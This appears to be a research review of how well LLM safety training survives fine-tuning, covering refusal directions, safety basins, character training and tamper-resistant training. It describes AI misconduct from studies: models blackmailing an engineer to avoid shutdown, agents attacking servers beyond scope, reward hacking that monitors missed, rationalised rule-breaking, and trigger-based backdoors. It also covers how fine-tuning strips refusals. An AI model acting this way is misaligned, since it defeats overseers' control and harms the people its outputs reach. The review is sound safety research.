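Work since 2024 has complicated the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests, tasks beyond the model's ability and requests too vague to answer. The directions differed, with the safety-related ones closer to each other than to the rest. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more bad requests but also more good ones. The study attributes this to a core of internal features shared by all the categories, plus category-specific features that mostly shape how the model words its refusal. Removing a direction left other components of refusal in place.

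*Minionese* (2026) summarizes two studies from 2025 that further revise this account. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal, and warn that seemingly separate directions may not be independent mechanisms. Zhao and colleagues found one direction for whether a request is harmful and another for whether the model refuses it. Under some jailbreaks, the refusal signal disappeared while the harmfulness signal remained.

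So the safety-trained models in these studies can arrive at a refusal in several ways, which probably explains why removing one direction doesn't always remove every refusal. More importantly, detecting harm and refusing are separate processes. An attacker can get harmful answers by weakening the link between them, even if the model can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A short training run may be able to do that more easily than it could teach or erase a body of knowledge.

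### Some changes to the weights matter far more than others

Peng and colleagues approached the question in 2024 by treating a model's weights as a point in space and asking how safety varies around it. In the notation of Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, θ is the safety-trained model's weights, d a direction of change and α the distance moved. The attack success rate at each point is

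f(α) = S(θ + αd).

When the weights are moved in a random direction, f stays low for some distance and then rises abruptly. The region where it stays low is the *safety basin*. This seems to conflict with the fine-tuning results, since a model that tolerates random changes to billions of weights can lose its refusals after a handful of training steps.

The difference between random and chosen directions explains most of the conflict. A small change to the weights changes the loss by roughly the size of the gradient times the distance moved along it. In a model with n weights, a random step typically has about 1/√n of the effect of an equally long step straight down the gradient, because most of the random step is perpendicular to the gradient. For a model with 7 billion weights, that fraction is about 1/84,000. The calculation holds only for small steps, and it applies to any behavior a model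 has learned, including arithmetic. A basin in random directions is therefore weak evidence that safety training will withstand someone who can compute a gradient.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, refined earlier results by choosing which directions to move the weights in. They defined the *alignment direction* as the difference between the safety-trained weights and the base weights, and found harmful directions by fine-tuning on harmful data. Llama 2 stayed safe when its weights moved far along the alignment direction, but it lost its safety after short moves along the harmful ones. Plots for Qwen 2 and Gemma 2 looked similar. The researchers call this shape a narrow safety basin.

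The paper also claims that changes at right angles to the alignment direction are the dangerous ones, but the evidence for this is weak. The cosine between the alignment direction and the harmful directions averaged 0.0006 (89.96 degrees), compared with 0.0085 (89.51 degrees) for random directions. In a space with billions of dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly at right angles, including the random ones that did so little harm in the original basin, so being at right angles can't be what makes a change harmful. The plots are better evidence. It is unsurprising that a model becomes harmful when its weights move in the direction harmful training moves them, but the plots also show how short a distance is enough.

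Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful, with a penalty on changes away from the alignment direction. The model gave unsafe replies 4.0% of the time, compared with 17.6% without the penalty, and was equally accurate on the intended task. The penalty may work simply by keeping updates small, since nearly all of an ordinary update lies away from any one direction.

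Bach and colleagues tested whether certain training examples push a model toward the edge of the basin. From a harmless public dataset, they took the 20% of examples with the largest gradients, the 20% closest to the median and a random 20%, and fine-tuned a model on each subset. They measured the basin's width with VISAGE, the average percentage of attacks that fail when the weights are randomly changed by up to a set amount, so a higher score means a safer model.

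| Training examples | Qwen 2.5 7B, basin score | Qwen 2.5 7B, attack success | Llama 3.1 8B, basin score | Llama 3.1 8B, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.5 | 2.1% | 67.7 | 3.2% |
| Middle gradients | 65.5 | 5.8% | 59.3 | 4.9% |
| Random | 57.0 | 12.7% | 52.8 | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 48.8 | 18.4% | 48.9 | 15.1% |

The examples with the largest gradients narrowed the basin most in both models. Many were tasks with very short answers, such as sorting a text into a category, where the safety-trained model would have written at length. This mismatch in format, rather than any harmful content, made the gradients large. Limiting the size of each gradient step didn't solve the problem, which suggests that the direction of these updates matters as well as their size. The direct evidence for this is modest. In some parts of the final layer, gradients from these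 examples pointed slightly more toward the pretrained weights than gradients from the middle group did (correlations between 0.18 and 0.41), but there was no effect in the middle layers.

### Elasticity and the pull of pretraining

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that fine-tuning may move a model back toward its pretrained state because developers pretrain on trillions of tokens and train for safety on only a tiny fraction of that amount. The paper calls this tendency to return to pretrained behavior *elasticity*.

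Their theory treats training as data compression. A model that gives a text probability p can be used to store it in −log₂ p bits, so a text with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. Lowering the training loss means storing the training text in fewer bits. A model with a fixed number of weights can't compress everything perfectly, so learning from one dataset leaves less capacity for learning from another.

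The proof relies on several assumptions. Every text is a sequence of zeros and ones, and the possible continuations form a branching tree. The model captures that tree only down to a certain depth, which is greater for larger models. The datasets are independent of each other, and the probabilities in each follow the same heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution, in which a few continuations are very common and most are rare. Finally, the model learns from all the datasets together.

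Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the smaller safety dataset and D₃ a still smaller one that stands for later fine-tuning. If k is the size of D₁ divided by the size of D₂, the theorem states that as D₃ grows,

rate of change for D₂ ∝ k × rate of change for D₁,

where each rate describes how well the model compresses that dataset. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the soft spring further than the stiff one. The size of a dataset plays the part of stiffness, so size multiplied by change comes out equal for both.

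A model might be trained on a million pretraining texts, 1,000 safety texts and 10 new ones, so k is 1,000. If the new texts shift compression of the pretraining data by 0.001 bits per token and the constant of proportionality is 1, the shift for the safety data is 1 bit per token, since 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 × 1. With 10,000 safety texts, it would be 0.1 bits per token. On this account, the model loses the influence of the smaller dataset first, and more safety data slows the loss.

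#### The experiments

Ji and colleagues split elasticity into two effects and tested each. One is *resistance*, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behavior. They fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets, saved versions along the way, and then trained later versions to imitate earlier ones and vice versa. Imitating an earlier version gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. Some gaps were clear (0.159 against 0.202 for Llama 2 on Alpaca), but others were negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). The loss also depends on how predictable the imitated replies are, so the earlier versions' replies may simply have been easier to copy.

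*Rebound* is the tendency of a model to return faster to its earlier behaviour the further training has moved it away. Researchers trained Gemma and Llama 2 models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe examples started out safer, but their safety fell faster and ended up lower than that of the others. The fall was steep at first, then levelled off. Rebound was stronger in models with more pretraining and in larger models, based on a comparison of Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights. It also appeared in a test of a model with 72 billion weights.

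In a reversed version of the experiment, models trained first to write negative film reviews and then to write positive ones showed the same pattern. Elasticity therefore isn't specific to good behavior. Any disposition instilled by a small dataset, including a harmful one, should be easy to remove with another small dataset. That fits poorly with the repair experiments described earlier, in which a few hundred safety examples failed to restore what a few hundred harmful ones had removed. Pretraining text may favor compliance over refusal, which would make safety training easier to remove than to restore, but neither study tested this.

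#### What the theory doesn't cover

The theorem applies to a model that learns from the three datasets jointly. In the worked case, the 10 new texts would be about one in 100,000 of the total, and joint training would change very little. A fine-tuning run trains on those 10 alone, after the rest of training has finished. The theorem doesn't account for the order of training, so it can't explain why six updates are enough.

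The formal result has other weaknesses. In the paper's equation, a higher compression score means a shorter code, but the text treats a higher score as worse. The proof also drops a term as large as the ones it keeps. Restoring that term leaves the ratio of the two changes at about k in magnitude but gives them opposite signs, so the theorem supports the size of the imbalance better than its direction. Ji and colleagues name the assumed distribution as the main theoretical limitation and say cost kept them from testing elasticity through a full course of pretraining and alignment.

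The theory and the rebound experiment also conflict on whether more safety data helps. In the spring comparison, a larger safety dataset acts like a stiffer spring and should yield less to fine-tuning. In the experiment, the safety scores of models trained on more safety data fell faster. Gradient size may be a simpler explanation for the faster fall. A model that gives refusals a higher probability has a higher loss on harmful answers, so fine-tuning on those answers moves it away from refusing in larger steps. This doesn't explain why those models also ended up with lower scores.

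Later evidence partly supports the idea that fine-tuning moves a model back toward its pretrained state. Bach and colleagues measured how far their fine-tuned models were from the pretrained and safety-trained versions. After training on the examples with the largest gradients, the Qwen model's KL divergence was 0.14 from the pretrained model and 0.25 from the safety-trained one. After training on the middle group, the figures were 0.18 and 0.17. The Llama model also moved toward its pretrained version, but even in the worst case it remained much closer to the safety-trained version (0.14) than to the pretrained one (0.51). Its attack success rate still rose almost fivefold, so a model can lose much of its safety long before it returns to its pretrained state.

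### Changing the input to a function and changing the function

A prompt changes the model's activations, and through them the reply. This can have large effects even though the weights stay the same. A few words at the start of a reply made a base model refuse and a safety-trained one comply. Arditi and colleagues also found, in a preliminary analysis, that some jailbreak strings suppress the refusal direction, so prompts and edits to the model can act on the same mechanism.

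A prompt can reach that mechanism only through the function the model has learned, and safety training has shaped that function for a great many inputs. An attacker who uses prompts has to search for a text where the training failed, whereas one who fine-tunes can follow the gradient. In the study by Che and colleagues, even prompt attacks that used gradients did worse than fine-tuning. A likely reason is that a prompt has to consist of whole tokens and work through fixed weights, while a gradient step can adjust billions of weights by tiny amounts, though no experiment here isolates that cause.

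The training objective may be another reason. In its standard form, safety training minimizes the loss L(θ) from the first section, a sum over many requests at the current weights θ. Adding new kinds of jailbreak to the requests extends the protection to more inputs, but no term in the sum depends on how the model would behave at θ + Δ, the weights after someone else's update. This training can therefore directly improve resistance to prompts, while any resistance to fine-tuning is a by-product. This is an inference from the formula, and it doesn't imply that resistance to fine-tuning must be small.

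The experiment with deeper safety training on Llama 2 fits this account. The new examples covered replies that had already begun to go wrong, and attacks that supply such a beginning then succeeded only a few percent of the time, down from about half. The same training gave the model little protection against harmful fine-tuning, which its examples didn't cover. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and all the models in these studies are open-weight models with at most 72 billion weights. Only the developers of the largest models of 2026 could measure whether refusals in those models are as shallow, or depend on as small a part of the network.

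## Experiments on whether values and character last longer than refusals

Refusals have been easy to remove partly because safety training changed so little. In Llama 2, it mostly changed the first few words of a reply. Character training aims to change more. A model that has learned why it shouldn't help someone poison a neighbor could apply that reason to cases its training didn't cover, and the reason connects with much else it has learned. The hypothesis is that a value learned with its reasons should survive training that would erase a mere habit of refusing, because the later training would have more to undo.

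There is some evidence that training a model on values generalizes more widely than training it on examples. Earlier Claude models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes work on this failure. According to Anthropic's summary, training on prompts similar to the test made blackmail much rarer on that test but didn't improve results on a separate, broader assessment. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably did help, although these texts looked nothing like the tests.

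Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained four models on a written description of a cautious attitude to money and other resources. When they changed the format of the test, the best character-trained versions of two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained directly on the original format. For the two Gemma models, training directly on the original format worked as well as character training or better.

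A value that reaches many situations may still give way when later training pushes against it, so durability needs its own experiments.

### Three constitutions with the same five rules

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested the hypothesis on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They wrote three constitutions with the same five rules: avoid serious harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favor America, and prefer six cheeses common in America to six European ones. The original model had neither of the last two preferences, so the researchers could use them to see how much of a constitution the model had learned and how much it retained later.

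The constitutions differed in the reasons they gave for the rules. One listed the rules without reasons. Another stated that the model had to follow the rules because its constitution assigned them. The third derived the other four rules from loyalty to America. For example, it justified avoiding harm by arguing that other countries will adopt American AI only if they trust it not to help people hurt each other.

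Character training had three stages. The model first learned from documents describing the rules. It then wrote answers with the constitution in its context, and supervised training taught it to give such answers when the constitution was absent. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a judge model rated as helpful and consistent with the constitution.

After training, all three versions nearly always chose the listed cheese and the American company. When the researchers asked for a reason, the version with assigned rules usually cited its constitution, and the version with the patriotic value cited benefits to America. But in simulated workplaces that tempt an agent to do harm, the version with assigned rules took harmful actions in 9.6% of runs and the one with bare rules in 6.5%, compared with 2.4% for the original model.

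### Rewarding harmful answers

Khursheed and colleagues then trained each model further with rewards that contradicted the rule against harm. They rewarded full answers to harmful requests that another model had disguised as math problems, and penalized full answers to the same requests in plain form. They tested the models on 313 other harmful requests disguised the same way. The percentages are the share of these 313 requests that drew an answer a judge model rated seriously harmful.

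| Model | Before | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original gpt-oss-20b | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Character-trained | at most 1.4% | 60% | 85–91% |
| Character-trained, with the constitution still rewarded on other requests | at most 1.4% | 16–32% | 57–73% |
| Character-trained on bare rules without the harm rule | 0.3–0.7% | 59% | not tested |

Character training delayed the change and did little to limit it. Continuing to reward the constitution on other requests helped more, but harmful answers were still rising when those runs ended. (The ranges in that row come from six single runs.)

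The last row is the strongest evidence against the hypothesis. A model whose constitution never mentioned harm resisted about as well as models that had learned the harm rule, so the delay can't have come from valuing harm avoidance. It may have come from the low starting rate of harmful replies. Reinforcement learning is slow when the model rarely gives a reply that earns the reward, and the character-trained models almost never answered disguised requests at first, with or without the harm rule. Suppose each reply has the harmful rate in the "Before" column, and each round of training samples ten replies to a request. The chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − (1 − 0.081)^10, or 57%, for the original model, and at most 1 − (1 − 0.014)^10, or 13%, for a character-trained one. The character-trained models would then earn fewer rewards early on and catch up later. The researchers didn't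 test this explanation, and another of their experiments limits how much it can explain. They used a different disguise that had drawn no harmful answers from the original model, and 150 steps of training still raised the rate to 96%, so a low starting rate may slow this kind of training but doesn't prevent it.

#### Reasoning around the rules

The models' written reasoning differed more than their answers did. By the end of training, 92% of the character-trained models' harmful answers came after reasoning that their rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model. In one case, the reasoning was that a shiv was "just a small weapon". In another, it was that the harm rule permitted an answer because the crime was "non-lethal".

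Khursheed and colleagues call this *motivated reasoning*, meaning reasoning toward a conclusion the model is already inclined to reach. The rewards depended only on the final answers, so training didn't directly teach the models to reason this way. The rules still shaped the character-trained models' reasoning after they had stopped preventing harmful answers. In about 86% of these models' harmful answers, the reasoning called the request harmful or considered whether to answer it, compared with 24% for the original model.

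The researchers suggest that training of this general kind might be one factor in recent incidents in which models broke rules they knew, though the experiment doesn't test this. In one incident, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's servers even though they had noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope.

Reminding the models of their constitution helped only a little. When Khursheed and colleagues put the constitution in the standing instructions, the rate of harmful answers fell in all 12 trained models. When they started the model's reasoning with a sentence about checking the constitution, it fell in 11. Most of the effect of the harmful training remained in both cases. Kabir and Tiganj got a stronger recovery from Qwen by instructing it to reflect on safety.

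### Rewarding shortcuts in code

In the other experiment, the training contradicted the rule against gaming evaluations. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score without doing the task, for instance by writing a program that recognizes the tests and returns the expected answers. Khursheed and colleagues trained the original model and two character-trained versions on coding tasks that rewarded such shortcuts. They then gave the models tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so any program that passed was cheating.

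On one set of these tasks, the original model's rate of cheating rose from 3% to 38%. The rate reached 52% for the version with assigned rules and 13% for the version with the patriotic value. Repeat runs of the same version varied so much that the researchers couldn't tell these two versions apart, so the gap isn't good evidence that having a reason helps. But they ran each version at most three times, which is too few to rule out a real difference.

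Character training had a more lasting effect on tasks that looked less like the training. When a writing task included the grading method (counting grateful phrases in a thank-you note, for example), the character-trained models still gamed the score about half as often as the original model did after the same training. The researchers also rewarded models for following the constitution in ordinary conversations during the coding training. This didn't reduce cheating on code, but on the writing tasks the two versions gamed the score 26% and 24% of the time, compared with 37% for both when the added conversations were rewarded only for helpfulness.

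Character training may also have made some cheating harder to catch. On one set of tasks from real software projects, three monitoring models flagged a smaller share of the cheating by the character-trained models than by the original model, apparently because the character-trained models cheated on tasks where cheating is less obvious.

### What remained and whether the reasons helped

Khursheed and colleagues tested honesty by pressing the models to state something they believed false. Training on disguised harmful requests increased lying in the original model but hardly at all in the character-trained ones. Coding practice, however, reduced honesty. Even ordinary bug-fixing, with the tests protected against tampering, raised lying from 18.6% to 25.2% in the version with assigned rules and from 18.2% to 22.7% in the version with the patriotic value.

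The tracer preference for American cheese mostly lasted, but the one for American companies often weakened. It weakened even in runs that didn't reward breaking any rule, and even when the researchers kept rewarding the model for following the constitution. The rewards for harmful answers and for cheating were unrelated to either preference.

The reasons made little difference. The three constitutions led to similar rates of harmful answers, and the models argued their way around the harm rule about equally often. The version with assigned rules gave fewer harmful answers than the others in only one training variant.

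An earlier study, *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li et al., 2026), had more encouraging results. Midtraining is further training on documents, between pretraining and the stages that produce an assistant. According to Khursheed and colleagues, the study compared a specification containing only rules with one that explained the values behind the same rules. Models trained on the explanations were less likely to reinterpret a rule in order to break it. The study did not test whether this lasted when models were later rewarded for breaking the rules, so both findings may be right. Explaining a rule may help a model apply it faithfully but do little to stop later training from removing it.

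The patriotic constitution is also an unusual test of whether giving reasons helps, because it treats avoiding harm as a means to national success, and the preference underlying that reason was the one that weakened most easily. A constitution that forbade harm out of concern for the people harmed might hold up better, but this experiment can't show whether it would. It used one small model, trained each constitution into it once, and relied on LoRA throughout.

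### Studies in which character training lasted or washed out

Results from other 2026 work are mixed, partly because the later training differed so much. Khursheed and colleagues report that, in the work by Kutasov and colleagues, the effects of Anthropic's constitutional documents persisted through reinforcement learning for harmlessness. This was a mild test, since the later rewards agreed with what the documents taught. Khursheed and colleagues also cite Schoen and colleagues (2025), who trained models not to scheme and found that the effect weakened only slightly after reinforcement learning for general ability.

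#### Training on beneficial traits

The best evidence that good character can withstand opposing training comes from OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). The researchers rewarded a model for showing 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in realistic conversations. These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning, and ordinary tasks made up the rest. The researchers then fine-tuned both this model and one from before the reinforcement learning to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice, and compared how far each one's scores fell.

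| Test | Fall for the earlier model | Fall after training on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, medical answers | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about the model's goals and behavior | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Training on the traits gave little protection in medicine, where the harmful training applied directly, but much more on the broader tests. However, the comparison model received none of the reinforcement learning, including the 95% unrelated to the traits. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of reinforcement learning of any kind might entrench a model's behavior in the same way.

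The prompting test has a fairer comparison, with a model that received the same amount of training but only on ordinary tasks. An instruction to act as a bad medical adviser lowered that model's average score on health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, while the model trained on beneficial traits fell from 0.455 to 0.336. An instruction to act as a careful adviser improved both about equally, so training on beneficial traits hadn't just made the model less responsive to instructions. For this model, there is therefore stronger evidence that values help against prompting than against fine-tuning.

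#### Documents about well-behaved AIs

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a less successful attempt. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which AIs act well and explain why, most of them stories or imitation news and papers. A second copy got documents in which AIs act badly, and a third got neither. All three then received reasoning training in mathematics, code and question answering, but no safety training.

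The three copies ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. The copy that had read about good AIs and the one that had read about bad AIs scored about the same on five of seven chat tests, and the latter behaved better on one of the other two. No copy's average score on the tests of agents differed significantly from the others'.

OpenAI writes that the effects tend to disappear after reasoning training. How closely a test resembles the documents may matter as much as the time since training on them, since the copies still differed on the questions most like what they had read. *Alignment Pretraining*, the source of the documents, had reported a gap of about 15 points between models trained on the two kinds, but it measured that gap on the same multiple-choice questions. The models may therefore never have acquired the disposition in agentic work, rather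 than acquiring it and then losing it.

#### A few contrary examples

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used an invented world where the model assigns crews to trading ships, either by following a charter that shares out the work by fixed rules or by choosing the cheapest crews. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then taught it the task with 8,192 examples in which both methods led to the same choice. In tests where the two methods conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

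The researchers repeated the last stage with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by ones that favored the cheapest crew over the charter's choice. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and less often when the charter's choice cost more. Price had little effect on the earlier version's choices.

The reverse experiment showed a smaller effect. After midtraining on text about profit-seeking dispatchers, the same share of contrary examples reduced how often the model chose the cheapest option from 92% to 46%. Picking the lowest price is a much simpler rule than the charter, which may be why the model learned it so thoroughly from a few examples.

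This test differs somewhat from removing an established habit, because before the final stage the model had read about dispatchers but had never practiced the task as an assistant. The ambiguous examples fit more than one motive, and 164 clear examples determined which one the model learned. A developer would have the same problem if its later training data rewarded good results and included a few cases in which breaking a rule produced them.

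Conversation with the altered model did not reveal the change, because it could still describe the charter and expressed agreement with it about as often as the version that followed it. In both this study and the one by Khursheed and colleagues, models could state a rule, and even reason about it, while acting against it. A developer who checks a trained value by asking the model about it could therefore miss that the value no longer affects its behavior.

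| Study | What the model learned first | Later training | Did it reward the opposite? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Constitutional documents | Reinforcement learning for harmlessness | No | Effect persisted |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | Beneficial traits | Fine-tuning on bad medical advice | Yes, in medicine | Little protection in medicine, more elsewhere |
| OpenAI | Documents about well-behaved AIs | Reasoning training | No | Little effect outside questions close to the documents |
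| Baines and colleagues | Documents about a charter | 8,192 task examples | Yes, in 2% of them | Charter choices 13%, compared with 90% without the contrary examples |
| Khursheed and colleagues | A constitution of five rules | Rewards for harmful answers in disguise | Yes | Nearly as harmful as the original model by 120 steps |
| Khursheed and colleagues | A constitution of five rules | Rewards for cheating on code | Yes | Cheated on code, but gamed writing tasks half as often as the original |

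### When narrow training changes character broadly

The hypothesis assumes that a connected set of values is harder to dislodge than a single habit, but those connections can also spread damage from one value to others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow kind of misbehavior, such as writing insecure code, could make it give harmful advice or deceive people on unrelated subjects. Several groups later found the same effect, which is called *emergent misalignment*. A common explanation is that a model learns many personas, or characters, from its pretraining text, and that training on narrow misbehavior makes a generally harmful one more likely to appear.

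In the experiment by Jagadeesh and colleagues, the bad medical advice lowered the earlier model's score on questions about its own goals by 0.46, more than it lowered its scores on medicine. The same researchers found that good behavior can also spread. When they rewarded beneficial traits only in conversations about health, the model improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health, including tests of whether it cheats on code.

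Training seems to strengthen or damage something broader than separate habits, though the evidence for a single underlying character is modest. Across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, scores on different alignment tests had an average correlation of only about 0.11. The damage also doesn't always spread. Khursheed and colleagues found almost no flagrant emergent misalignment after either kind of opposing training, although harmful actions in the simulated workplaces became more common.

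This is a reason not to design a constitution in which every rule depends on one value, because later training that weakens the value may also weaken the rules. Khursheed and colleagues saw no clear sign of that in the patriotic version, whose rules held up about as well as those in the other versions.

### Planted behaviors that outlasted safety training

An older study, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), seems to contradict the idea that anything trained into the weights is easy to remove. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared in the input, and the behavior survived later safety training. Taken alone, this could suggest that bad dispositions last longer than good ones.

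A simpler explanation is that the misbehavior depends on a trigger. If the safety training never includes the trigger, the model never misbehaves during training, so there is nothing to correct. Similarly, an ordinary safety test didn't detect the secret phrase that Qi and colleagues trained into GPT-3.5, because the test prompts didn't contain it.

Khursheed and colleagues trained a model for 150 steps with an arbitrary opening paragraph as the trigger. They rewarded harmful answers to requests that began with the paragraph and penalized harmful answers to requests that didn't. Midway through, the model answered up to a third of harmful requests even without the paragraph. By the end, it answered fewer than 1% of harmful requests without the paragraph and 96% of those with it. The penalties had restricted the harmful behavior to requests with the trigger but had not eliminated that behavior.

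### Whether durability depends on what later training touches

Many of these results fit the rule that a disposition lasts unless later training rewards its opposite in similar situations. In a control experiment, Khursheed and colleagues replaced the disguised harmful requests with harmless ones and kept the rest of the training the same. Harmful answers to disguised requests then rose only to about the original model's level, around 8%. Changing what the training rewarded had a much larger effect than changing the reasons in the constitution.

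But values can also weaken when later training doesn't reward against them. Training on ordinary bug-fixing made two models lie more, and the preference for American companies often faded. Baines and colleagues found the same when they replaced the supervised examples in their shipping task with reinforcement learning, although following the charter and choosing the lowest price still earned the same reward. Among models that answered without reasoning first, those trained on the charter ended up only 8 percentage points more likely to follow it than those that weren't, compared with 34 points after supervised training. Models that did reason first sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew.

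A developer therefore can't use the subject of its next training run to predict which commitments are at risk. It would have to test the model's behavior after each stage, and published work often doesn't include such tests. Anthropic, for example, says it didn't check whether the gains from its experiments with automated alignment research persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

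Removing a commitment deliberately is easier, because an attacker can choose training that directly contradicts it. On the subject that the later training rewarded, character training delayed the decline in one study and made it slightly smaller in another. Its benefits were clearer on other subjects, but those benefits don't hinder an attacker who wants only one kind of harmful answer.

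## How tamper-resistant training works and what its inventors reported

In tamper-resistant training, the developer anticipates attempts to remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning and adjusts the model before release so that these attempts have little effect. Standard safety training does not account for later fine-tuning.

Researchers use tamper-resistant training with different aims. Some want refusals to survive fine-tuning, so that the model still declines harmful requests it knows how to answer. Others try to remove or scramble the model's harmful knowledge and make it hard to relearn. Still others leave harmful knowledge out of the pretraining data. Only the first aim preserves a trained commitment, since the other two make the model unable to help.

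*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions for a good defense. An attack should take more training than the attacker can carry out, the model should stay as useful as before, the protection should cover harmful examples that the developer didn't train on, and honest users should still be able to fine-tune the model for harmless tasks. The first condition isn't enough by itself, since a model with random weights would meet it.

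### Training against a simulated attack

The idea of simulating the attacker goes back to Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues' *Self-Destructing Models* (2022). They wanted a model that, when fine-tuned for a harmful task, would do no better than a model trained from random weights on the same examples.

The researchers tried this on a very small language model and a collection of professional biographies. They wanted the model to recognize a person's profession but be useless for identifying gender. In each round of training, a simulated attacker fine-tuned the model to identify gender. The researchers then changed the weights from which the attacker had started, so that the next attack would work less well, while training the model to stay good at professions. Afterward, real fine-tuning attacks of up to 1,000 steps did about as badly as they would have from random weights, though the training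 had simulated only 16 steps. An older method that hides gender information without simulating fine-tuning had no effect on the attacks. The model kept its accuracy on professions, but that was the only task the training explicitly protected.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, adapted the idea to chat models. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), begins with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and then repeats these steps:

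1. In the inner loop, copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy on harmful data for 64 steps.
2. Measure how unsafe the attacked copy is, and compute the gradient that would make it safer.
3. Compute a second gradient, at the original weights, that preserves performance on ordinary text.
4. In the outer loop, apply both gradients to the original weights and discard the copy.

In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimize

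λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR)] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain).

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over the attacks used in training. L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, is low when the attacked model is still safe, as measured on the data D_TR. L_retain, the retain loss, is measured on ordinary data, D_retain. It is the usual loss for predicting text plus the squared difference between the model's current activations and its activations before TAR began. The two λ values set how much each loss counts.

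TAR computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it directly to the original weights, θ. This avoids tracing how a change in θ affects all 64 steps of the attack, which an exact gradient would require.

A toy model with two weights, a and b, illustrates the procedure. The first weight, a, is how much the model knows about a harmful subject, and b is how readily it uses that knowledge. Its harmful skill is ab. Ordinary safety training has set b to 0 and left a at 1. The attacker wants a skill of 1, so it minimizes ½(1 − ab)². The defender wants the attacked copy to have a skill of 0, so L_TR is ½(ab)². Both use a step size of 0.5.

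| | a | b | Harmful skill, ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After one attack step | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After two attack steps | 1.13 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Original weights after one outer update | 0.68 | −0.47 | −0.32 |
| After one attack step | 0.37 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| After two attack steps | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

The first attack reaches a skill of 0.84. At that point the gradient of L_TR is 0.63 for a and 0.95 for b, and subtracting half of each from the original weights gives a = 0.68 and b = −0.47. The same two-step attack then reaches only 0.06, but four more steps bring it to 0.82, so the update has only delayed the attacker. It has also reduced a by about a third, which would hurt any harmless task that relies on the same knowledge. A retain loss of ½(1 − a)² would pull a back toward 1 in the next update.

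The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. Henderson and colleagues had tried to make the attacker's loss as high as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues did this with a large model, the loss rose sharply during the first few attack steps and then fell again. For hazardous knowledge, they therefore trained the attacked copy to spread its probability as evenly as possible over the possible next tokens. This hindered the simulated attacker through all 64 steps.

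#### What TAR achieved

Tamirisa and colleagues tested knowledge and refusals separately. To test knowledge, they applied TAR to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights and gave it multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%. They ran up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives averages over the attacks and compares TAR with LLMU, the earlier method that best withstood them.

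| Subject | Original model | After TAR | After TAR and attack | After LLMU and attack | Unrelated knowledge, original → after TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

TAR kept most of the hazardous knowledge from coming back, but it lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by 10.6 points on average. In each case the loss exceeded the one-tenth limit that Hossain and colleagues set for attacks.

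The averages also overstate the defense's strength, because an attacker needs only one attack that works. TAR was less reliable against LoRA-style fine-tuning and against some step sizes unlike those used in its training. The researchers added some attacks to their tests after finding that these broke earlier versions of the method. This makes the tests tougher than most, but it also suggests that researchers might find more successful attacks if they kept looking.

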